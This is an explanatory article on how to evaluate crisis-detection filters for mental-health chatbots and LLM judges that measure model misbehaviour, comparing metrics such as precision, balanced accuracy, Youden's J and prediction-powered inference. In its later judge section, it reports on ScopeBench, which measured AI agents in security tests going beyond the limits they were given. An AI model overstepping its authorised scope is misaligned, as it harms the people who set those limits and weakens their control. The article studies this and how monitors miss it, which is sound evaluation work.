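Language models wrote the 1,800 test messages. The 900 crisis messages consist of 100 each on abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence towards others, plus 100 that mix several of these. The other 900 are about everyday health matters such as appointments, insurance, test results and diet. Two licensed clinicians labelled all the messages and agreed almost perfectly.

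The set is evenly split, so the study's plain accuracy equals its balanced accuracy. The last two columns below assume that only 0.5% of messages are crises. The precision figures are the study's projections, and the accuracy figures follow from the error counts.

| Filter | Misses (of 900) | False alarms (of 900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy at 0.5% prevalence | Precision at 0.5% prevalence |
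|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 9 | 7 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 38% |
| NVIDIA | 217 | 220 | 75.9% | 75.6% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI | 523 | 1 | 41.9% | 99.9% | 70.9% | 99.6% | 68% |
| Flags nothing | 900 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 99.5% | none |

When 0.5% of messages are crises, OpenAI's filter has the highest plain accuracy of the three, although it misses 58% of crises. Verily's filter is less accurate than one that flags nothing. By the crossover formula, OpenAI's filter is more accurate than Verily's whenever fewer than about 1.2% of messages are crises. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain suicidal indicators, and at that prevalence a filter that flags nothing is more accurate than any of the three.

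OpenAI's filter also has higher precision, but Verily's catches far more crises. In a million messages with 5,000 crises, OpenAI's filter would catch about 2,100 and raise 1,100 false alarms, while Verily's would catch 4,950 and raise 7,700. Switching from OpenAI's filter to Verily's adds about 2.3 false alarms for each extra crisis caught, which almost any service would accept. If crises made up 0.05% of messages instead of 0.5%, the figure would still be only about 23.

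The projected precision of OpenAI's filter is also very uncertain, because it depends on a single false alarm. Nelson and colleagues give an interval of 30% to 95%, and they found no significant difference in specificity between OpenAI's filter and Verily's. The 68% was calculated from a rounded specificity, and the unrounded counts give 65%.

The comparison used the OpenAI model's ready-made yes-or-no flag, so the sensitivity of 42% describes only one possible cut-off.

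Eight of the nine authors report working for Verily and owning equity in it, and Verily paid for the study. Verily staff also chose the crisis categories, produced the messages and labelled them. The filter and the labels therefore reflect the same company's idea of a crisis, while the rival filters were built around other categories, though this doesn't make the counts wrong. The messages were also fairly easy to classify, since 91% of the crisis messages state the risk explicitly.

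### The same filters on a second dataset

Nelson and colleagues repeated the comparison on 794 messages from a public NVIDIA dataset. Half were again crises, but this time all the messages were chosen because they concerned suicide and self-harm. Two clinicians, one from outside Verily, reviewed the existing labels and changed 55.

| Filter | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Precision at 0.5% prevalence |
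|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 98.2% | 85.9% | 92.1% | 3.4% |
| NVIDIA | 90.7% | 88.7% | 89.7% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 4.2% |

The balanced accuracy of Verily's filter fell by only seven points, but its false positive rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.8% to 14.1%. At 0.5% prevalence, its projected precision fell from 38% to 3.4%, and it would raise about 140,000 false alarms per million messages.

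OpenAI's filter had a sensitivity of 88%, compared with 42% before, probably because its categories cover suicide and self-harm but not psychosis or neglect. Verily's filter still catches more crises, but at 0.5% prevalence, each extra one now comes with about 80 false alarms instead of 2.3. Some caution is warranted with NVIDIA's results because the dataset includes messages the company used to train its filter.

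The difference in specificity is probably mostly due to the harmless messages, since a collection about suicide contains more harmless messages that resemble a crisis than a set of questions about appointments and insurance does. If 1 in 20 harmless messages in live use were as hard to classify as those in the second dataset, and the rest were as easy as those in the first, Verily's filter would wrongly flag about 1.4% of harmless messages. If 0.5% of all messages were crises, its precision would then be about 26%.

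*Beyond the Flag* (2026) takes all its posts from Reddit forums about crises, so the negatives are less severe posts on the same subject. Commercial moderation services reached an F1 of 0.860 on this test, but the paper warns that the score measures how well they separated high from low severity, not how well they detected crises. It also warns that the test's class proportions can't show how many alerts a live system would raise. For the next version, the researchers plan to add ordinary posts, record each post's chance of selection so that they can reweight the results, and report detection and severity separately.

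### How a correct flag becomes a false alarm

Nelson and colleagues also published results for each kind of crisis. For neglect, OpenAI's filter has a plain accuracy of 73.9% and a sensitivity of 9.7%. A filter that flagged nothing would have a plain accuracy of 93.7%, because only 113 of the 1,800 messages involve neglect.

The sensitivity is low because neglect lies outside the filter's purpose. The accuracy is harder to interpret, since every other kind of crisis counts as a negative in this row. Combining the row with the overall results shows what the filter did:

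| Message | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 11 | 102 |
| Another kind of crisis | 366 | 421 |
| No crisis | 1 | 899 |

The study counts 367 false alarms for neglect, but 366 of them are correct detections of other crises. (The published table lists the 367 under false negatives and the 102 misses under false positives. The sensitivity and specificity in the same row show that the two columns are swapped.)

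A perfect crisis detector would do worse on this measure, with an accuracy of 56.3% for neglect, because it would flag all 900 crises and 787 of them don't involve neglect. NVIDIA's filter has accuracies of 50% to 56.5% across the categories, mostly because of the scoring method, though Nelson and colleagues call them a sign of inconsistent detection. The scoring suits Verily's filter, which identifies the kind of crisis, but the other two filters were judged on a general flag.

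Sensitivity for each category doesn't have this problem. OpenAI's filter caught 85 of the 126 messages that involve suicide, or 67.5%. If only the messages without any crisis count as negatives, its balanced accuracy for suicide is about 84%. That is a fairer summary of its performance on a task it was built for than the overall 70.9%, but the filter still missed about a third of the messages that involve suicide.

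### ASTRA and the accuracy of 94%

ASTRA is a program that reads a whole conversation between a user and an AI therapist, then marks eight kinds of risky behaviour, four by the user and four by the therapist. It runs OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat model with a prompt written by clinicians. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) reports an accuracy above 0.90 in every category.

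Three licensed clinicians wrote the 100 test conversations and were told to make half of the risky behaviour subtle. Two people then coded each conversation, and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows the results for four of the eight categories, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| Behaviour | Conversations with it (of 100) | Plain accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Balanced accuracy |
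|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User shows signs of self-harm | 21 | 100% | 79% | 100% (84–100%) | 100% |
| User misuses the tool | 13 | 96% | 87% | 85% (55–98%) | 91% |
| Therapist mishandles self-harm | 23 | 94% | 77% | 74% (54–90%) | 87% |
| Therapist is rude or repetitive | 25 | 91% | 75% | 68% (46–85%) | 83% |

ASTRA flagged all 21 conversations in which a user showed signs of self-harm. It was less reliable at detecting when the therapist mishandled such signs, for example by encouraging self-harm or failing to respond properly. It missed six of the 23 conversations in which this happened and raised no false alarms among the other 77. Its 94% accuracy is therefore a weighted average of 100% specificity and 74% sensitivity, with specificity given more than three times as much weight.

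The balanced accuracy of 87% is a rough estimate, with a 95% posterior interval from about 76% to 93%. The measured specificity was 100%, but the true value could be as low as 95%. If one live conversation in 1,000 contained a mishandled disclosure of self-harm, ASTRA's precision could therefore be anywhere from about 1.5% to 100%.

Szoke's team tested whether the errors leaned towards misses or false alarms and found no significant bias, but warned that the test may have been too weak to detect one. The team changed the prompt halfway through and analysed each batch of 50 conversations separately. For mishandled self-harm, each batch had three misses and no false alarms. If both kinds of error were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur 25% of the time in a single batch, but the combined split of six misses and no false alarms would occur only about 3% of the time. One such result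 among eight categories isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to suspect that ASTRA is too reluctant to flag therapists.

Szoke suggests that a safety monitor should perhaps accept more false alarms so that it misses fewer crises. Smoke detectors may be deliberately designed this way to reduce the risk of missing a fire, and Szoke says organisations that monitor AI therapists should have enough staff to handle the extra false alarms. Szoke also says the results don't show that ASTRA is ready for live use.

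### MindGuard and the choice of cut-off

MindGuard is a pair of small filters, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, from the digital health company Sword Health. They classify each message a user sends to an AI therapist, using the earlier conversation as context. They check for two kinds of risk, harm to the user themselves and harm by the user to someone else. Talking about depression or past trauma counts as safe unless there are signs of current danger.

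In *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), ten clinical psychologists played patients in conversations with an AI therapist. Three others labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages, or turns, from 67 conversations. They judged 42 turns (3.7%) unsafe, 20 for self-harm and 22 for harm to others. This mix of safe and unsafe turns looks more like live traffic than Verily's does, but the psychologists playing patients were told to act out both low-risk and high-risk conversations, so 3.7% isn't an estimate of how common unsafe turns are in live traffic.

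The labellers agreed unanimously on 94.4% of the turns, but raw agreement, like plain accuracy, can be high simply because nearly everything is safe. They disagreed on about 64 turns, more than the 42 that ended up with an unsafe label. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Farinhas and colleagues report AUROC and the false positive rate at 90% and 95% sensitivity. They avoided precision, sensitivity and F1 at a single cut-off because each application needs its own cut-off, and scores at one may not represent a filter's performance at others. At 90% sensitivity, MindGuard 8B wrongly flags 3.1% of safe turns, compared with 6.6% for Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B. The table converts these rates.

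| Filter at 90% sensitivity | False alarms (of 1,092) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 34 | 96.6% | 93% | 53% | 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 72 | 93.3% | 92% | 34% | 1.3% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 96.3% | 50% | none | none |

Llama Guard and MindGuard have nearly the same balanced accuracy, although Llama Guard raises twice as many false alarms for the same number of correct detections. Their plain accuracy differs more, but by that measure a filter that never flags anything scores three points above Llama Guard and just below MindGuard.

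An appendix to the study shows what each filter does with its default yes-or-no answers:

| Filter | Unsafe turns missed (of 42) | Safe turns flagged (of 1,092) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 12 | 17 | 97.4% | 84.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 16 | 14 | 97.4% | 80.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21 | 11 | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| MindGuard 8B | 5 | 32 | 96.7% | 92.6% |
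| Flags nothing | 42 | 0 | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| MindGuard 4B | 6 | 40 | 95.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 33 | 22 | 95.1% | 59.7% |

Llama Guard 3 8B misses half of the unsafe turns and still has a higher plain accuracy than MindGuard 8B. MindGuard 4B misses only six unsafe turns, but a filter that flagged nothing would have a higher plain accuracy.

The results for Llama Guard 3 8B support the decision to consider more than one cut-off. At its default cut-off, it catches 50% of unsafe turns, but at a lower one it catches 90% and wrongly flags fewer than 7% of safe turns. Its main fault is that the default cut-off is too high, which an operator with access to its scores can correct.

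By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B looks useless at 90% sensitivity, where it wrongly flags 82% of safe turns, but its default answers catch 62% of unsafe turns and wrongly flag only 1.3% of safe ones. The study took the filter's score from the probability of the word "unsafe" in its answer, and this score evidently does little to distinguish risky turns from safe ones among those the filter passed. The AUROC calculated from the scores is 0.795, slightly below the 0.803 calculated from the yes-or-no answers alone. Someone who plans to use the default answers would learn more from the appendix than from the main results.

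Merging the two kinds of risk also hides differences in how well a filter detects each. MindGuard 8B caught all 22 turns about harm to others but missed five of the 20 about self-harm, the same number that gpt-oss-safeguard 120B missed. Based on this test, a service that only looks for self-harm has no reason to prefer MindGuard for its sensitivity at default settings, although MindGuard is far smaller and cheaper to run.

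All of this depends on 42 unsafe turns from about 17 conversations. Even if the turns were independent, a filter that catches 38 of 42 could have a true sensitivity from about 77% to 97%, so a cut-off that gives 90% sensitivity in this test may not do so in live use.

Farinhas and colleagues also tested whether a filter improves an AI therapist's behaviour. A language model played patients who revealed a crisis partway through a conversation, and a flag from the filter triggered an instruction to the therapist model to respond to the danger. One therapist model, GLM-4.6, failed to intervene 25.1% of the time without a filter and 7.6% of the time with MindGuard 4B. Failures fell by 70% with MindGuard and by 44% with gpt-oss-safeguard 120B. GLM-4.6 also labelled MindGuard's training data and graded these conversations, so the comparison may favour MindGuard.

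### A random sample of real conversations

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, has published one of the few tests on real conversations. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

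To check this screening, clinicians read 600 of the conversations without seeing its results. They found real signs of risk in six of them (1.0%). The screening flagged all six and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, so its balanced accuracy was 99.6% and its precision was 54.5%. Its plain accuracy was 99.2%. Flagging nothing would have had a plain accuracy of 99.0%, with only one fewer conversation classified correctly.

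Six positives are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. The 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%, so the balanced accuracy could be as low as about 77%. Reading 600 real conversations is a lot of work for clinicians, yet it gave a less certain estimate of sensitivity than the 23 invented conversations in the ASTRA test. But the real sample does provide an estimate of how common crises are among these users and a precision measured at that prevalence, which the invented conversations can't.

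It also shows how staffing can determine a cut-off. In September 2025, clinicians reviewed any conversation that the screening had flagged in at least one of its four readings, unless Ash's own safety filter had already caught it. They had 276 conversations to read, of which 45 (16%) showed real risk. Stamatis and colleagues found this volume unsustainable, so in December they required at least three flags out of four. The clinicians then had 68 to read, of which 35 (51%) showed real risk.

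Among the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags, the review found none in which Ash had failed to offer help to someone at risk. This is some evidence that the stricter rule hid few cases that needed attention, though the true rate of such failures could still be almost 1%.

### What a miss costs in care

When a filter misses a crisis, the harm is greatest if nothing else in the system responds to the person. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, sent 2,046 messages to five language models and rated the replies. The models generally handled explicit disclosures well but did poorly with indirect ones, and harmful or inappropriate replies were most common for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, whereas GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. The danger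 of a miss therefore depends partly on which model answers the message.

Ash shows how a good second layer can reduce the harm. Clinicians found 80 conversations with real risk that its safety filter had missed, but the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury. If leaving someone with no help at all is as bad as 1,000 unneeded banners, and the chatbot leaves someone without help in only 3 of every 80 misses, an average miss is as bad as about 38 banners. This assumes that offering a crisis line is enough, which it often isn't.

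Dedicated health products can fail in this way too. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports on a February 2026 *Nature Medicine* study led by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York. The researchers found that ChatGPT Health showed crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm.

### What a false alarm costs in care

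A false alarm can also do harm, especially in therapy, where people need to talk about painful things. Farinhas and colleagues warn that unnecessary escalation can damage trust and make people less willing to share their thoughts. Someone who mentions an old suicide attempt and gets a hotline number may not mention it again. An AI therapist that ends the conversation may cut the person off from support, whereas a coding assistant can safely refuse a dangerous request.

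False alarms do more harm when other people get involved. With Trusted Contact alerts in ChatGPT, OpenAI warns the user before the human review, so a false alarm reaches the user even if the reviewers then stop it. If they don't, the contact learns that the user discussed suicide but gets no transcript, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend*. Withholding the transcript protects the user's privacy, but the contact then can't check whether the alert was a misunderstanding.

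The most drastic response is to hospitalise someone against their will. Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025) describes a study of such decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Patients were assigned to doctors almost at random, and some doctors hospitalised 64% of their patients while others hospitalised 93%. This allowed the researchers to estimate how hospitalisation affected people whom one doctor would have admitted and another would have sent home.

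In those cases, hospitalisation raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. It also raised the risk of a charge for a violent crime by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. Earnings fell and more people used homeless shelters, which may explain part of the harm. The results come from one county and don't apply to patients whom every doctor would have admitted. The patients also weren't false alarms in the usual sense, since someone had already brought them in for an emergency examination. Still, the study undermines the assumption that escalating a doubtful case is always the safe choice.

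### How low can precision be?

Researchers have estimated how many false alarms are worth accepting for some kinds of care. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) cites an economic analysis of tools that predict suicide attempts among primary care patients in the United States. At a specificity of 95%, a tool that triggers safety planning and follow-up phone calls is cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the people it flags later attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the minimum is 1.7%.

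A minimum precision of 0.8% allows 124 false alarms for each correct flag, which implies that one correct flag is worth 124 unnecessary rounds of planning and phone calls. For therapy, the number is about 58. The choice of intervention alone changes the acceptable number of false alarms by a factor of about two, although the outcome to be prevented is the same.

Such a tool needs surprisingly little sensitivity. The review *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care* puts the requirements for planning and phone calls at a sensitivity above 16% and a specificity above 94%, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 55%, barely better than guessing. For therapy, the requirements are 35% and 95%, or a balanced accuracy of 65%. Many existing tools perform in this range. The meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found sensitivities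 generally below 50%, specificities above 90% and very low precision.

Chatbot filters have an easier task, since they detect a crisis in what someone has just written instead of predicting an attempt months ahead. The limits on how many false alarms to accept per crisis caught can't simply carry over, but they show how much the choice of filter depends on the limit used. If 0.5% of messages were crises, Verily's filter would raise about 80 more false alarms than OpenAI's for each extra crisis it caught on Verily's second dataset. Verily's filter would be the better choice with a limit of 124 false alarms per crisis, and OpenAI's would be better with a limit of 58.

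Seyedsalehi and Fazel object to dismissing a tool for low precision alone. Low precision may not matter if a flag leads to a harmless intervention with other benefits. They would set the cut-off separately for each intervention and group of patients, after checking the tool's calibration. As far as they know, no trial has tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

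## Choosing a classifier that measures how often a model misbehaves

A company can check whether its new model breaks a policy more often than the old one by running a classifier over thousands of responses from each and comparing the shares it flags. Researchers call a classifier used this way a *judge*, and it is often a language model itself. Nobody blocks a response or calls a relative because of a single flag, so the judge only has to get the two shares right, or at least the difference between them.

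False alarms and misses can therefore cancel out in the measured rate. A judge that misses 50 violations and wrongly flags 50 harmless responses gives the correct rate, though it would make a poor filter. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge that checked recommended titles against a catalogue made 8 false alarms and 16 misses, which changed the measured rate by only four percentage points.

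### Youden's J as a slope

Let *x* be the true share of a model's responses that break the policy, and *y* the share that the judge flags. Some flags come from violations and the rest from harmless responses, so

*y* = sensitivity × *x* + false positive rate × (1 − *x*)

Collecting the terms in *x* gives

*y* = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × *x*

The bracket is Youden's J. On a graph of *y* against *x*, the judge is a straight line that starts at its false positive rate and rises with slope J. When two models' true rates differ by Δ*x*, the starting point drops out of the comparison:

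Δ*y* = J × Δ*x*

A judge with a J of 0.6 shrinks a true difference of ten percentage points to six. A judge with a J of 0 gives the same measured rate for every model, and one with a negative J makes the worse model look better.

Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, use this as their main argument for choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which always ranks judges in the same order as J. They want a score that doesn't change with the share of violations in the *golden set* (the labelled responses used to test the judges), stays the same if "safe" becomes the positive class, and counts performance on both classes equally. F1 meets none of these requirements. Their argument also assumes that a judge has the same error rates on every model it compares, an assumption they list among the paper's limitations.

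Weighting the two classes equally is right for the slope, since a point of sensitivity and a point of specificity each add 0.01 to J. But it is wrong for the level of the measured rate, because if 1% of responses are violations, an extra point of false positive rate raises the measured rate by 0.99 points, while a lost point of sensitivity lowers it by only 0.01 points.

Collot and colleagues' first case uses two judges and a golden set of 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. The last row of the table follows from their counts.

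| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76% | 57% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |
| Plain accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Measured rate (true rate 8.3%) | 19.6% | 11.6% |

B scores higher on plain accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice because it preserves more of a true difference. With only 83 violations, though, A's six-point lead in balanced accuracy has a 95% interval from about −1 to 13 points, if the two judges' errors are independent. B's estimated rate is also much closer to the true rate.

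A larger public comparison has the same pattern. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, ran seven safety judges on about 35,000 chatbot answers to disguised harmful questions in Chinese. Plain accuracy picks Qwen3Guard, at 83.6%, which catches 45% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 7% of safe ones. Balanced accuracy picks YuFeng-XGuard, which catches 64% and wrongly flags 12%. Their J values are 0.39 and 0.51. PolyGuard flagged 43% of unsafe answers and 69% of safe ones, for a J of −0.25, so it would tend to rank chatbots backwards. (Language models supplied most of the reference labels, and experts checked samples.)

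### Signal and noise

J measures how much of a true difference in misbehavior rates appears in the measured rates. Random variation can still make that difference hard to detect, and a judge with many false alarms adds a lot of variation. Collot and colleagues don't calculate this effect for their two judges, but it can be calculated from the published rates.

Suppose that each judge reads *n* = 10,000 responses from each of two models, and that the responses are independent. The measured difference is J × Δ*x*, and its standard error is

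√(*y*₁ × (1 − *y*₁) / *n* + *y*₂ × (1 − *y*₂) / *n*)

For judge A and two models with true rates of 1% and 2%, the measured rates are 0.15 + 0.61 × 0.01 = 15.61% and 0.15 + 0.61 × 0.02 = 16.22%. The difference is 0.61 points, which is 1.18 times its standard error of 0.52 points. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| True rates | Judge | Measured rates | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Ratio |
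|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | A | 15.61% and 16.22% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.18 |
| 1% and 2% | B | 8.49% and 8.98% | 0.49 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| 8% and 10% | A | 19.88% and 21.10% | 1.22 | 0.57 | 2.14 |
| 8% and 10% | B | 11.92% and 12.90% | 0.98 | 0.47 | 2.10 |

Judge B is slightly better at telling the first pair of models apart, despite its lower J, and judge A is slightly better for the second pair. The judges tie at a true rate of about 6%. Neither is much use for the rarer behaviour. Perfect labels on 10,000 responses would give a ratio of 5.8 for the first pair, so an evaluator would learn as much from perfect labels on about 440 responses from each model as from judge B's labels on 10,000.

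The second case in the same paper is a clearer exception. Judge A has a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 97.5%, and judge B has 20% and 100%. J is 0.225 for A and 0.20 for B, so balanced accuracy favours A, and Collot and colleagues again call that choice correct. But at true rates of 1% and 2%, B's ratio is 2.59 and A's is 0.96, so A would need about seven times as many responses to match B. B is the better judge for small differences at any true rate below about 62%. Its specificity was measured on 800 harmless responses, so the true figure could be a little lower than 100%, but B would still clearly be better at 1% and 2% if it wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless responses.

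For small differences, the ratio is proportional to

J / √(*y* × (1 − *y*))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is this expression multiplied by √(*x* × (1 − *x*)), which is the same for every judge. So the judge with the highest MCC at the true rate of two similar models separates them best. MCC changes with prevalence, but this common criticism matters little here if the evaluator calculates MCC using the rate expected in the models rather than the rate in the golden set. The judge with the highest J often has the highest MCC too. Among the seven judges that Yang and colleagues tested, YuFeng-XGuard gives the best ratio even at rates of 1% and 2%.

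Collot and colleagues did include sampling noise in a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, and balanced accuracy was still the best metric for choosing a judge. Each scenario had three judges and five models, and the best judge was the one whose measured rates put the most pairs of models in the right order.

| Score used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
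|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (mean of the F1 of each class) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Plain accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The set-up suits J. The models' true rates ranged from 1% to 50%, so neighbouring models differed by about eight points on average, a gap usually large enough to detect despite the noise. The judges' sensitivities and false positive rates ranged from 0 to 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. Much of the task was therefore to avoid judges that no evaluator would consider, which J does well. A further test made violations rarer in the golden set, down to 0.5%, but the paper describes no matching change in the models. Choosing between two decent judges to compare two well-behaved models is a different problem from the one tested.

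The report of the simulation is also inconsistent. The main text gives 200 responses per model and a golden set of 800, while the appendix gives 2,000 for each and reports that these settings produced the same results. The text gives the extra ranking error from using accuracy or F1 as roughly 30–50%, but in the table the loss is twice as large with accuracy and nearly three times as large with F1.

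### Correcting the measured rate

If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can run the straight line backwards. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*x* = (*y* − false positive rate) / J

If judge A flags 20% of a model's responses, the corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.61, or 8.2%. Without the correction, A overstates the rate of any model that misbehaves less than about 38% of the time.

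Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, brought the correction to language-model judges, along with a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*y*(1 − *y*) / *n* + (1 − *x*)² × variance of specificity + *x*² × variance of sensitivity] / J²

For judge A, with 10,000 responses and the golden set of 1,000, this gives 8.2% ± 3.9 points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so running the judge on more responses would barely make the estimate more precise.

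The correction divides by J, so it becomes less stable as J shrinks. An error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes 1.6 points when J is 0.61, 5 points when it is 0.2, and 10 points when it is 0.1. When J is 0, the correction is undefined.

The formula also changes which labels are best to collect. Collot and colleagues describe an evenly split golden set as ideal for measuring a judge. However, the best split for correcting judge A's measurement is about nine harmless responses for each violation when the true violation rate is 8.2%, because the false positive rate then matters much more than sensitivity.

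Published corrections fail in several ways:

- **Too few labels.** In the study of recommended titles, one dataset had only three labels from which to estimate specificity, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.
- **Labels from a harder set.** *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied error rates measured on a full benchmark to easier subsets of it, and 30 of 35 corrected values exceeded 100%.
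- **A judge that flags nothing.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with a sensitivity of roughly 20% that reported no defects at all in one set of conversations. No correction can recover the true rate from that.

Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does whenever the measured rate is below the judge's false positive rate of 3.2%. Such a zero means only that the judge raised no more flags than would be expected from false positives alone.

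*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) came close to having the second problem. It measured how often eight AI models, acting as agents in authorised security tests, went beyond the limits they had been given. An automatic check proved some violations, and a judge examined the remaining runs. On an initial set of 100 labelled runs, the judge caught every violation, but its specificity was only 65.4%, based on 26 harmless runs. An expert then labelled 100 runs from the actual evaluation, and after reweighting, the judge's specificity was 90.5%.

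The judge flagged 22.7% of the Claude Opus 4.8 runs it examined. The second specificity gives a false positive rate of 9.5%, so the corrected rate is (22.7 − 9.5) / 0.905, or 14.6%. The first gives a false positive rate of 34.6%, which would make the corrected rate negative for Claude Opus 4.8 and for five of the other seven models.

### Human labels with or without a judge

Anyone who pays people to label responses could estimate the rate directly from those labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a better estimate than the labels alone, assuming the same number of human labels and unlimited responses for the judge. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge never helps unless both are at least 85%. At 90%, it helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses, both must be about 99%. None of the seven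 judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbots was good enough, though one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

In *prediction-powered inference*, the evaluator takes the judge's rate on all the responses and uses the same labels to correct it, subtracting the average amount by which the judge overstated the rate on the labelled responses. A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts the judge's weight. If the judge is useless, its weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels, so the error doesn't grow without limit as J shrinks.

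Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that even the basic version has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. On real votes between pairs of chatbots, with a tenth of the votes used as labels, the Rogan–Gladen intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++.

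The benefit of adding a judge also depends on MCC. When the judge can classify unlimited responses, PPI++ has a variance of (1 − MCC²) times that of the human labels alone. At a true rate of 8.3%, Collot and colleagues' first pair of judges both have an MCC of about 0.42, so using either one reduces the variance about as much as collecting 22% more human labels. Their difference in balanced accuracy has almost no effect on how useful they are for estimating the misbehavior rate.

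A drawback of prediction-powered inference for rare behaviour is that it requires the labelled responses to be a random sample of those under evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when violations are more common in the labelled set than in the evaluated responses, so an evaluator whose labelled set is full of deliberately collected violations can't use it without reweighting. The Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid in that case, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

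### When error rates differ between models

The slope argument applies when the judge has the same error rates on both models, because both then lie on one straight line. If the error rates differ, each model has its own line, and the measured difference between the models can have the wrong sign.

Suppose one model breaks the policy in 2% of responses and another in 1%. Judge A wrongly flags 15% of the first model's harmless responses but 16% of the second's, perhaps because the second discusses dangers at more length when it refuses. The measured violation rates are 16.2% and 16.6%, so the safer model looks worse. Detecting that one-point difference in false positive rates would take about 10,000 labelled harmless responses from each model, far more than comparing the two models without a judge would take.

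The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix a wrong sign if it uses the same error rates for both models, because it divides the measured difference by J, which makes the difference bigger but leaves its sign unchanged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example from the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the judge's task was to classify whether a model's reasoning led to the right answer. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the judge, Mistral Large, marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct and only 75% of Gemma's.

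| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The first two estimates get the direction wrong with high confidence. PPI++ gets the direction right, but its interval also misses the true value. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, a difference large enough to warn anyone who checked. The warning was much weaker on the mathematics questions, where the difference in J could have been due to chance. Yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were practically tied.

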